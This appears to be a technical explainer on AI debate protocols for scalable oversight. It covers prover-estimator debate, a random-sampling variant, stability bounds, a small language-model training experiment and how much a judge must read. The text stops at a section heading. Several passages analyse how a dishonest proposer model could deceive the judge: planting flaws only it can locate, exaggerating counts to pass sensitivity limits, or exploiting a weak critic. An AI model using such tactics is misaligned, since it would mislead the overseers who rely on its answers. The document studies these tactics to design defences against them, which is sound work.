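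To maintain its position, the critic must give only a 20% probability to most of the three subclaims being true, while keeping its probability for each subclaim as close to the truth as it can. It does this best by giving 20% to all three being true and 26.7% to each of the three combinations in which exactly two are false. Each subclaim is false in two of those three combinations, so its probability of being true is 1 − 0.533 = 0.467.

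The critic gains 0.356 at the opening by understating the main claim, but loses 0.533 later. It loses the same amount if it corrects the error partly after the split and partly at the end. The split lets the critic reduce its error from 0.8 to 0.533, a factor of 1.5, but the weight on the loss rises by the same factor. If all gains and losses had the same weight, the critic would gain 0.8 at the opening and lose only 0.533 at the verdict, so it would benefit from lying.

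### A false claim with a hidden flaw

Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true, and exactly one of them is false. Neither model can tell which one, as with the blocks of numbers that might contain a factor. A critic that had to pick one subclaim to dispute would miss the flaw nine times in ten.

In prover-estimator debate, the critic can give the main claim a probability of 0% and give 10% to each of the ten combinations with exactly one false subclaim. The proposer answered "true", so it gets no reward at the opening. It gets none after the split either, because every combination makes the main claim false, which agrees with the critic's 0%. Each subclaim now has a 90% probability of being true. If the proposer picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages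 zero. The proposer would have earned the opening reward by admitting that the main claim was false.

This works only because the critic gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims. Separate probabilities can't express the belief that exactly one subclaim is false. If ten subclaims were independent and each 90% likely, all ten would be true about 35% of the time. That contradicts the critic's 0% probability that all ten are true, and the proposer could earn reward from the difference.

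The general proof of soundness uses the same idea. The critic's probabilities need not be right about any particular subclaim, as long as the proposer cannot detect a pattern in the errors. For example, a weather forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days might forecast 30% every day. Only someone with more information, such as a barometer reading, could make money by betting against these forecasts. The critic therefore has to use all the information that the proposer has.

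Formally, let x be a question and h(x) the critic's probabilities for the answers. Let f be any calculation, with a result between −1 and 1, that the proposer could make from the question, a set of answers and the critic's probabilities. The critic's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such f,

|E[f(x, true answers, h(x))] − E[f(x, answers drawn from h(x), h(x))]| < δ,

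where E is the average over questions and random draws, and δ is a small number.

Each reward in the debate is a calculation of this kind, so it would be almost the same on average if the true answers replaced the critic's draws. With the true answers, the subclaims always give the right result for the current claim, and the reward depends only on the error in the critic's earlier probability. The proposer can't predict the direction of that error, because the earlier probabilities were also indistinguishable from the truth. The proposer therefore gains at most 2δ per round on average, plus the opening reward.

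Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a critic exists by constructing one. They start with all combinations equally likely and look for a calculation f that separates the critic's draws from the truth by at least δ. They shift the probabilities to reduce the gap, then look for another such calculation. This is a form of online gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate through many small corrections, and a known result limits the number of corrections to the order of 2^q/δ². Nobody can run this procedure on a hard problem, because each correction depends on the true answers, so training would have to find a suitable critic some other way.

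### Stability

Stability describes how far small errors in the subclaims can change the main claim. Let z be the true answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be a random set of answers in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be linked in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

P[z′ gives the wrong result for the claim] ≤ ρε.

In the three-subclaim example, at least two answers have to be wrong to change the majority. If each is wrong with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3ε/2, which happens when the errors always come in pairs. This gives ρ = 1.5.

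Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider whether most studies of a drug find that it works. If two thirds do, a sixth of all the studies would have to come out the other way to overturn the majority. That is a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. The margin matters more than the number of studies. In Li and colleagues' example of a majority of 50 papers out of 99, one mistaken paper is enough to change the result, so ρ = 50. If a claim needs all of its q subclaims to be true, as in most mathematical proofs, ρ = q.

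Without stability, a critic can reduce its penalty by denying a true claim. This happens in the earlier example, with three true subclaims and ρ still at 1.5, if the rule changes so that all three must be true. The critic assigns the main claim a probability of 0% and each combination with exactly one false subclaim a probability of one third. It receives no penalty at the opening or after the split. At the verdict, the critic's probability for the subclaim is 66.7%, the judge finds the subclaim true, and the critic receives a penalty of 0.333. An honest critic would have received a penalty of 0.444.

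This critic gives exactly the probabilities that an honest critic would give if one of the three subclaims were false and nobody knew which. The protocol can't reward that answer in one case and properly punish it in the other. Raising ρ to 3 makes honesty the critic's best choice again, because the penalty for an honest critic is then only 0.111, while the penalty for the denial is still 0.333. But this cuts the honest proposer's reward to a quarter.

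Soundness does not require stability. The critic's defence against a false claim relies only on probabilities that the proposer can't distinguish from the truth, and these exist however unstable the argument is. The protocol may reject a correct answer because its argument is unstable, but a proposer can't use an unstable argument to gain from a wrong answer.

The current definition dates from July 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem. It replaces conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the truth of others) with marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim on its own). The two can differ greatly. If two studies rely on the same data, each may have a 50% chance of being sound, but if the first is sound, the second almost certainly is too. Three of the coauthors of the revised paper, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang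 Xun, found and fixed the error. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the older scoring and theorem, so its summary of the guarantees is out of date.

### The guarantees in full

Let V be the total payment to the proposer.

**Completeness.** Suppose that the proposer can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that its argument might reach. Suppose also that its argument is ρ-stable. If each condition holds for at least a share 1 − γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of questions an honest proposer can secure

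E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

where the average is over the random draws. This holds against every critic, including one with unlimited computing power.

**Soundness.** For every proposer, there is a critic that holds the average payment over all questions to

E[V] ≤ P[the proposer answers correctly]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as the designer wishes. The critic needs a computation of size at most of order

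q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. A call to one of the proposer's own abilities counts as a single step.

With ρ = 1.5 and one split, a proposer that always answers correctly can get a reward of 0.444 per debate. A proposer that is right on 70% of questions gets at most 0.311 + η against a good enough critic. Giving wrong answers therefore lowers the proposer's reward, even if nobody ever finds a flaw in its arguments.

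The term 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, arises because the critic assigns a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers. It equals 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. The proposer can therefore split its claim into only a few subclaims at a time, and the theory treats q as a constant that does not grow with the problem.

This restriction is awkward for evidence that comes in large batches. A proposer can't put 99 studies into one split, and dividing them into small groups may change the answer. For example, suppose five of nine studies are favourable, and the studies are divided into three groups of three that contain three, one and one favourable studies. Two of the three groups are then mostly unfavourable, even though most of the studies are favourable.

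Deep arguments create a different problem, because the honest proposer's reward shrinks with every split. Suppose an argument goes through twelve successive splits into three true subclaims, each decided by majority. The full tree has 531,441 claims at the bottom, so a critic in ordinary recursive debate that guessed where a single flaw lay would find it about once in that many debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, which here is about 130. If each split were instead decided by a two-thirds majority, with ρ = 4, that number would be nearly 17 million.

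### What training would have to reach

The second theorem combines completeness and soundness into a prediction about training. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a strategy and the critic then plays its best reply. Suppose that the proposer can answer the necessary subclaims, and that its arguments are stable, each with probability at least 1 − ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. Suppose also that η = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ and that both players come within α of their best possible payments, where α < ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. Then

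P[the proposer answers correctly] > 1 − 5ε.

Of the 5ε, 2ε allows for questions on which the proposer lacks an answer or a stable argument, ε for the critic's imperfect probabilities, and 2ε for slightly suboptimal play. With ε = 0.01, the proposer answers more than 95% of questions correctly.

In the example with twelve splits and ρ = 1.5, both models would have to come within about 0.00005 of their best average rewards, while a single verdict can change a reward by up to a whole unit. Noise from the verdicts could easily hide such a small difference.

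Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer can check whether training has worked by looking at the proposer's average reward. If the proposer can't find stable arguments that it knows to be correct, its average reward falls below a known threshold. But a high reward is reassuring only if the critic plays close to its best reply, since a proposer can also get a high reward by exploiting a poor critic.

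The critic's best reply depends on the proposer. The proof builds the critic by repeatedly playing the proposer against itself, which is possible only once the proposer's strategy is fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer. Li and colleagues consider this guarantee much weaker than a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does. They expect training to be more stable and tractable when each side has a dominant strategy, because the critic then does not have to adapt to every change in the proposer.

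Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting the critic's probabilities by sampling a model's answer several times, or by reading off the probability it gives to the word "true". Both models could also mark whether each step of an argument seems right, so that a developer could compare their confidence.

### Questions the average leaves out

The soundness guarantee holds on average over the questions used in training, so the critic may still lose on some questions where the proposer lies. A proposer could be honest on 97% of questions and wrong on the rest, and still satisfy the theorem with ε = 0.01. This may be enough for training, where many debates together shape the model. It offers less protection if the rare wrong answers include the most dangerous ones, such as advice on whether a new system is safe to deploy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that an average-case guarantee is necessary,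 but leave the proof as an open question. Li and colleagues have since used a different protocol to obtain a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems.

The critic must also know whatever the proposer knows. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if only the proposer knew where the flaw was. In the example with ten subclaims at 90% each, that proposer could pick the false one, say that its 90% is too high, and earn 0.9. That is twice what an honest proposer earns with ρ = 1.5 and one split, so the proposer would profit from planting a flaw that only it could find.

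Irving replied that the two models are meant to have the same abilities, for example because they are copies of one model. The critic may also need access to the proposer's context or private reasoning. Irving accepted that the argument fails if the proposer is stronger than the critic or very different from it. The judge can still be much weaker than both, but a weak model can't safely play the critic.

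### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

A long proof in which every step matters is the clearest case of a correct but unstable argument. A critic can assign a small chance of error to each step and a large one to the conclusion. An honest proposer is then rewarded only for the critic's small misestimate at the step it chooses, even if both models can identify the proof as correct.

Barnes, whose experiments with people had exposed the problem, argued in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscation. In those examples, it was hard to tell a large, delicate but honest argument from an obfuscated one. A protocol can always be sound by distrusting both. Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims.

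Barnes saw two ways forward. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because short, stable arguments exist for most of what models know. The honest debaters in the early experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a protocol might detect whether the debaters would know which branch of an argument was false if one were. A mathematician, for example, can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even in a long proof. Prover-estimator debate doesn't use such knowledge, since it requires a stable argument whether or not the debaters would know where a flaw was.

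Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible, but the proof relied on the old definition. Even if a similar result holds under the new one, a developer still needs a way to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Barnes mentions a possible counterexample from Christiano, in which a model learns to translate a language without seeing translated texts. The model may translate well without having a compact argument for why a sentence means what it does.

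Independent evidence also doesn't help if the proposer can't evaluate it. Irving notes that an algebraic trick can rewrite a problem so that plenty of independent evidence supports the answer. But the proposer generally wouldn't know the answers to the rewritten subclaims, so completeness would fail for a different reason.

In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested a test of how often stable arguments can be found. Two models see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and a judge who cannot see the proof must decide whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest model could describe a different correct proof, so the honest model would have to argue about which approach is more natural or clearer. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

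Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that, if delicate claims turn out to be mostly mathematical, debaters should have to prove them in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks each step. They would use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For a research report, debaters might give a formal proof of the statistical method and debate whether it suits the data. This would not help with delicate arguments that nobody can formalize, such as a legal case in which every element of an offence depends on someone's judgment.

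### The first experiment with language models

Guan and Hou appear to have run the only published experiment that trains language models in prover-estimator debate. They used questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and began with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the judge.

Training updated the critic in every round and the proposer in every fifth, in line with the theory. After up to 100 rounds, neither had clearly learned its role. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, the proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and the proposer's behaviour had hardly changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days.

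In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the proposer's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The critic gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. Such subclaims can't form a stable argument, and the judge's verdict on one of them gives the models almost no information about the original answer.

Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the failure is structural. They argue that rewards that favour honesty in equilibrium do not necessarily lead ordinary training to that equilibrium, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. Their proposer also barely changed, so their results can't show where successful training would lead. Kenton and colleagues did get a proposer and critic to learn with a far more capable model, though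 in a game without subclaims.

The training also differed from the theory in how the critic was rewarded. Guan and Hou scored the critic by the squared difference between its probability and a label from the stronger models. In the protocol, the critic learns from the reward it transfers to the proposer, and the judge has to settle only the last claim to calculate that transfer. Labels for the other subclaims would not be available in the cases the protocol is meant for, where nobody can tell which subclaim is false.

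The experiment did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it did not test how the protocol handles obfuscation. Guan and Hou recommend working up to that test in stages. They would first use final claims that a program can check, then train the critic until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let both models adapt to each other.

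## Can the critic pick claims at random and still keep the guarantee?

The critic can pick claims at random and still keep the guarantee if the proposer first commits to an answer on every subclaim and its argument does not depend on just a few of those answers. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic draws a subclaim at random with carefully chosen probabilities, so it never has to work out which one is false.

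In their example, an AI agent does a research project in social science and claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this claim if most of the published papers on the subject support it. Each subclaim is then that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

### One run of the protocol

The players agree beforehand on the rule that combines the subclaims (here, a majority vote), the number of splits d, and a limit ρ on sensitivity.

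1. The proposer answers the main question.
2. The proposer splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. The proposer loses if these answers, put through the rule, contradict what it has already said about the current claim.
3. The critic calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the proposer loses.
4. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim, using odds from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the proposer has made d splits.
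5. The judge decides the last claim, and the proposer wins if it gave the same answer.

The order matters. A proposer that could see the draw before answering would tell the truth about that subclaim and lie about the others.

The rule also has to reject splits that do not settle the claim. A proposer that lists only favourable papers could answer every subclaim truthfully and still be wrong about the literature. The theorem assumes that the rule rejects such a list and that people can easily check this. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that most real arguments contain at least one such point, where a mistake in setting up the problem ruins everything that follows.

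### How many answers would have to be wrong?

Suppose the proposer lists 99 papers and says 66 of them support the assumption. A majority is at least 50, so if the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, and at least 17 of the 66 favourable answers are wrong. A critic that draws one of the 66 at random picks a wrong answer with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. The sensitivity is the inverse of that bound, 66/17, or about 3.9, which is close to the value of 4 for two-thirds majorities in general.

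With only 50 favourable papers, where one wrong answer overturns the majority, the sensitivity is 50.

The table shows other margins. Its last column gives the number of runs that would catch a false answer with 99% probability if the argument had three splits, all with the same margin.

| Papers the proposer counts as favourable | Fewest wrong answers if the majority claim is false | Sensitivity | Chance of drawing a wrong answer | Runs for 99% detection |
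|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 34 |
| 90 of 99 | 41 | 2.2 | 46% | 47 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 268 |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% | 746 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 2% | about 576,000 |

With a limit of 4, a dishonest proposer loses immediately unless it counts at least 66 papers as favourable. A wider margin requires more false answers, which makes the critic more likely to pick one at random.

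A claim that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has a sensitivity of q, but its denial has a sensitivity of only 1. For example, if the proposer says that a proof fails at step 7, the critic draws step 7 and the judge checks it.

### From examples to a formula

For a majority vote, the critic can pick each favourable answer with equal probability. Other rules need unequal probabilities, and research on Boolean (yes-or-no) functions provides a general method for finding them.

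A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing the proposer's answers to exactly those subclaims changes the result. If the proposer says that three subclaims are all true and the majority decides the result, each pair is a sensitive block. One crude measure of sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Here that number is 1, since any two pairs share a subclaim. *Fractional* block sensitivity lets blocks overlap if each counts only in part. Each of the three pairs can count as one half, for a total of 1.5.

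In general, each sensitive block gets a weight w_B, and the fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible value of

∑ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve routinely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that its value equals the stability ρ in prover-estimator debate. Each weight w_B is the probability of a harmful pattern of errors divided by ε, the greatest chance of error that the definition of stability allows for any one answer.

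Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. In this case the dual puts weights tᵢ on the subclaims instead of the blocks and looks for the smallest possible value of

The total weight is ∑ tᵢ, where each subclaim i has weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in every sensitive block B add up to at least 1.

The critic solves this problem and draws subclaim i with probability tᵢ/∑ tⱼ.

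Suppose the claim that a drug works requires genuine trial data and support from at least two of three analyses of the data. The proposer says that all four subclaims are true. Fake data alone would make the claim false, so the data needs a weight of 1. Any two faulty analyses would also make it false, so each analysis needs a weight of ½. The weights total 2.5, so the critic picks the data 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. This gives it at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim in either case. With equal odds, it would check fake data only 25% of the time.

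Chen and colleagues propose spot checks for a single prover, with no critic, that also pick each claim with equal probability. Li and colleagues show that the condition these checks rely on is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity.

A rule with q subclaims can have almost 2^q sensitive blocks, so the linear program may be too large to solve for a complicated rule. Majority votes avoid this problem because of their symmetry. In the example with 66 favourable papers out of 99, each favourable answer gets a weight of 1/17 and the other answers get zero.

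### Why a false answer eventually loses

For the proof, suppose the proposer has answered the current claim wrongly, and let B be the set of subclaims it then answers wrongly.

- The proposer's answers must lead to its wrong result, or it would lose in step 2.
- Correcting the answers in B would lead to the right result, so B is a sensitive block.
- The dual gives every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1, and all the weights together come to at most ρ, or the proposer would lose in step 3.
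- The critic therefore draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

If it does, the debate continues on another claim that the proposer has answered wrongly, and the same reasoning applies. After d splits,

P[the proposer loses] ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

An honest proposer with a robust argument never loses, because every path leads to a correct answer. This assumes that the judge never errs, that the proposer can answer every subclaim it might need, and that each of its splits stays within the limit ρ.

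With 99 subclaims per split, three splits and ρ = 4, each run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. The chance that a false answer survives 293 independent runs is at most (63/64)²⁹³, or just under 1%. The judge decides one claim per run, or 293 in total, whereas the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. The proposer saves less work than the judge because it answers 297 subclaims in each run, or about 87,000 over all 293 runs.

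The developer should reject the answer after a single loss, since an honest proposer with a robust argument will never lose. A majority verdict over the runs would be a mistake because a lying proposer may win 63 runs in 64.

Random selection does not require the errors to be independent. If many of the 66 favourable papers rely on the same flawed data, many of the proposer's answers are wrong together, and a random draw is more likely to pick a wrong answer. Shared data is a problem for the rule, however, because a majority of papers that all depend on one survey may be poor evidence for the assumption. UK AISI lists detecting such hidden links between pieces of evidence as a separate research problem.

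### What changes from prover-estimator debate

Both protocols handle the same class of problems, those that the proposer can split into robust arguments whose parts it can answer. They differ in what the critic must do and in what they guarantee.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's task | Give a probability to every combination of subclaims | Calculate weights and draw a subclaim |
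| Next subclaim | The proposer's choice | A random draw |
| Protection against false answers | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategies |
| What the critic must know | Whatever the proposer knows | The rule and the proposer's answers |
| Debates needed | Of order ρᵈ | Of order ρᵈ |

The worst-case guarantee matters most for rare but dangerous questions. In every run where the proposer lies, it has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of losing, no matter how rarely it lies.

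The critic can also be much weaker than the proposer. A proposer gains nothing from planting a flaw that only it can locate, because it cannot predict which claims the critic will pick. The bound holds even if the proposer has unlimited computing power.

A claim can also be split into more subclaims. The bound on the critic's work in prover-estimator debate contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For 99 subclaims, this factor is about 10⁸⁹. With a majority rule, the new critic only has to count the favourable answers and divide.

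Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both sides. This is clearly right for an honest proposer that can meet the limit, since it wins every run whatever the critic does. For the critic, the theorem guarantees a minimum chance of success against every proposer, which is not quite dominance. A critic that knew which subclaim was false would do better to pick it than to choose at random. Over enough runs the difference is small, because the random critic already wins almost every time. In practice, it matters more that the critic needs no retraining when the proposer changes.

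However, the new protocol does not strengthen the training signal much. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, an honest proposer earns 1 per run and a dishonest one may earn 63/64 on average. As in prover-estimator debate, the difference shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further split.

### When the truth itself is a close call

Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. The majority claim is true, but with a limit of 4, a proposer that reports the real count loses immediately. If it exaggerates and reports 66, 16 of its answers are false, and the first draw hits one of them 24% of the time. If the real count were 49, the majority claim would be false, and reporting 66 would require 17 false answers, one of which the first draw would hit 26% of the time. The protocol can hardly distinguish the two cases, and in both it rewards exaggeration over an honest count.

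The theorems do not cover such questions. UK AISI makes the same point about prover-estimator debate, which could output anything on problems with no perfect answer. A developer should therefore treat a loss for excessive sensitivity as leaving the question unsettled, not as evidence that the answer is wrong. Buhl and colleagues take this view of unstable arguments in prover-estimator debate, but add that a protocol is not very useful if it leaves a large share of the relevant questions unsettled. It might also help to let the proposer say that it has no robust argument and receive a reward between those for winning and losing, which would give it less reason to exaggerate.

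### Why more cleverness would not save many checks

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if the only way to learn what a person would judge is to ask them.

If the proposer in the example with 66 favourable papers is telling the truth, a checker reads m of the papers and accepts the claim. However it chooses which papers to read, some group of 17 favourable papers includes, on average, at most 17m/66 of the papers it reads. If those 17 papers were flawed and everything else were the same, the majority claim would be false, but the checker could notice only by reading one of the 17, which happens with probability at most 17m/66.

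The sensitivities of successive splits multiply. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, describe this property for functions nested inside one another. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any checker there is a false version of the claim such that

|P[accepts the true version] − P[accepts the false version]| ≤ m/ρᵈ.

A checker that is right 99% of the time in both cases therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 splits, that is 63 questions. The protocol asks the judge 293, so no method this accurate could cut the number by a factor of five.

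The bound applies to one particular argument, and another argument for the same answer may be more robust. The bound also depends on the claims at the bottom of the tree all being different, because if they were all the same, a single question would settle the whole tree.

The bound counts the critic's questions about human judgment together with the judge's, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't break it, even though the judge there answers only one question. In that protocol, the critic already knows or can predict what people would say about every step, and it has to work through the whole argument, which here means all 970,299 claims. The bound therefore limits the total work of checking, and a critic that predicts people well could still do most of that work for them.

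If checkers can only ask questions, they can't use some powerful mathematical methods. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of any true claim in PSPACE without a critic. The method rewrites a chain of yes-or-no steps as an equation between polynomials and tests it at random numbers other than 0 and 1. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but can't give an answer at a point "between" two clauses. Li and colleagues think it's implausible that anyone could adapt such methods to human judgment, because that would essentially require reading the code that implements the judgment.

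*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) gives this pessimism formal support. It proves that no short proof system can verify computations that consult a random function, even if the prover and the verifier exchange messages. Verification can become possible when the source of answers has extra structure. Chen and colleagues show that one question is enough if the source is a low-degree polynomial, and that a database can be put into this form. Nobody has shown that human judgment has comparable structure.

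### What is left of debate

The critic in this protocol does a calculation and a random draw instead of arguing, and for a simple rule a short program could do both. The protocol resembles a financial audit in which the auditor picks receipts at random and rejects any accounts that a single bad receipt could overturn. It keeps debate's method of narrowing the dispute along one path, so the judge sees only the claim at the end of it.

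The original design failed because the critic had to find the false subclaim. This version solves that problem because the critic only has to understand how the argument is structured.

Picking at random wastes whatever the critic does know. If the critic can see that one favourable paper is a fraud, the random draw will usually pick a different paper. The protocol could fix this by letting the critic choose freely in every second run and drawing at random in the others. An honest proposer would still win, because it wins whichever subclaims come up. In the example, 586 runs would still include the 293 random ones that the guarantee needs, and a critic that knew where the flaw was could win in the first run it controlled.

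Even then, the judge would hear no objections to the claim at the end of the path. UK AISI notes that prover-estimator debate had already dropped the original design's counterarguments. It asks whether a new protocol could restore them, perhaps through cross-examination, without also bringing back obfuscated arguments. Li and colleagues hope that a critic able to solve the same problems as the proposer could use that ability to get past their lower bound, but they leave this open.

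### Why step-by-step proofs gain nothing

In a proof, every step has to be right. Suppose a proposer splits a million-step proof into 100 parts, splits each part into 100 smaller parts, and splits each of those into 100 single steps. Each split has a sensitivity of 100, so the guaranteed chance of catching a single false step is only 1 in 100³, or one in a million, per run. Smaller splits don't help, because halving the proof about twenty times gives a sensitivity of 2 at each split, and 2²⁰ is again about a million. Reaching 99% detection would take about 4.6 million runs, so checking every step once would take less work.

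The false argument that 985,961 is prime has the same form. It needs all ten blocks of possible factors to be empty, which gives it a sensitivity of 10. With a limit of 4, the proposer loses immediately, so the hidden factor doesn't help it. But a proposer that used the same argument for a real prime would also lose.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against one person's mistake, but it does not make a proof less sensitive. If step 412,007 is false, a majority will say so when asked, but somebody still has to ask about that step.

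The guarantee is stronger for arguments with only a few delicate points. Suppose an argument has three splits, where the middle one needs all ten of its subclaims and the other two are two-thirds majorities. If the designer sets a separate limit for each split, the sensitivities multiply to 4 × 10 × 4 = 160, and 735 runs give 99% detection. With a single limit of 10 for every split, the guaranteed chance of detection per run would fall to one in 1,000, because a dishonest proposer could make all three splits delicate. Engineers can make some fragile computations robust, for example with error-correcting codes, and UK AISI asks whether anything similar is possible for arguments in ordinary language.

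## How much judging does each design save, and what if the judge errs?

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the judge answers one question per run, but the 293 runs in the example with 99 papers would still take about 24 hours at five minutes a question. To compare designs, one has to distinguish the bits of the debate that the judge reads, the questions the judge answers, the debates a developer has to run, the minutes all this takes, and the work that moves from the judge to the models.

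### Why 33 bits can settle a billion steps

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed how much a judge must read in a debate. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, for the honest side to always be able to force the right verdict. The debaters may write as much as they like, since unread bits don't count.

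Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer, and each gate combines two bits into one.

1. The proposer writes down the output of every gate.
2. The critic accepts this or gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, then the proposer's value for the gate and for its two inputs, which takes three more.

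The total is log₂ s + 3. For a billion gates, that is 30 + 3 = 33 bits.

Another method can reduce how much the debaters write. They start at the circuit's output and take turns pointing to the input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the question itself. The judge reads one bit per level of the circuit, plus the last one. If a billion gates form a balanced tree with 30 levels, the judge reads 31 bits and the debaters write only 30. But if the gates form one long chain, this method takes about a billion bits, so the first method is far better.

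The same method works for every problem that debate can decide. A judge that runs in polynomial time can be written as a circuit whose number of gates, m, is polynomial in the question's length, n. After an ordinary debate, the proposer writes out what that judge would compute, the critic points to a gate, and a new judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. If m is n², for example, log₂ m is 2 log₂ n. Conversely, a judge that reads ℓ bits can consult only 2^ℓ different places, so a debate of polynomial length is enough when ℓ grows logarithmically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the problems a judge can settle by reading a logarithmic number of bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that is fixed for each question length.

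For a million-bit question whose answer can depend on every bit, the judge must inspect at least around 20 bits. The paper gives that figure as the number needed however complex the problem, but if the judge circuit has n² gates, where n is the question's length in bits, the upper bound is 43. Both numbers are tiny, and proving that debate needs much more would be hard. A proof that some problem in P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best such result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

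The definition assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For the billion-gate circuit, the debaters only have to evaluate the gates. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, the honest side must first find winning moves in the underlying debate, which no real model could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether limited debaters can keep the number of bits logarithmic, and whether debates between language models behave this way.

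Bits are also a poor measure of human work. Thirty of the 33 bits only specify which gate to check, and checking it takes no judgment. Deciding whether a study has a serious flaw produces a single bit, but it may take a person an afternoon.

### What each design asks for

In the table, q is the number of subclaims per split, d is the number of splits, and ρ is the stability. The last column lists how researchers have measured the judge's effort.

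| Design | Questions for the judge | Work for the models | Main assumption | Effort measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive critique | One comparison at the top level | Two pieces of work at every lower level | Each level is easier to judge than the one below | Minutes: 10–16 for a second-order critique |
| Verified critique | Expert grades in early training | Many checks of each proof, then checks of those checks | The second critic generalizes to proofs that experts can't grade | No |
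| Critique with a witness | One claim per unresolved dispute | Answers, critiques and votes | A critic finds a short witness to any error | Share of disputes: 7% |
| Critique, with or without rebuttal | One verdict per answer | One critique, or several speeches | The critic classifies better than the judge, and the judge checks | Tokens: 31,000 without rebuttals, 60,000 with them |
| Trained debate | One verdict per answer, from eight votes | Training in both roles | Rules stop the critic from exploiting the judge | Model votes only |
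| Questions to saved copies | One final dispute | Several tries at each question | The honest side can find the error | No |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One, if people agree on the answers | Writing and checking the whole argument | The argument is short enough to write out | No |
| Market making | One final belief per training question | Learning the answers to all smaller questions | Training settles on correct answers | No |
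| Prover-estimator debate | One per debate, over about ρᵈ debates | The critic's work can grow as 2^(3q) | Arguments are stable, and the critic knows what the proposer knows | No |
| Random sampling | One per run, over about ρᵈ runs | q answers at each of d splits per run | Arguments are robust, and the judge never errs | No |

Nobody has timed the designs with the strongest guarantees. Among the others, only recursive critique has figures for human time, and those exclude the lower levels, where people also did the work.

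Debate can also require more training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Their proposer therefore took longer to reach its best accuracy than one trained without a critic.

### One question or 293

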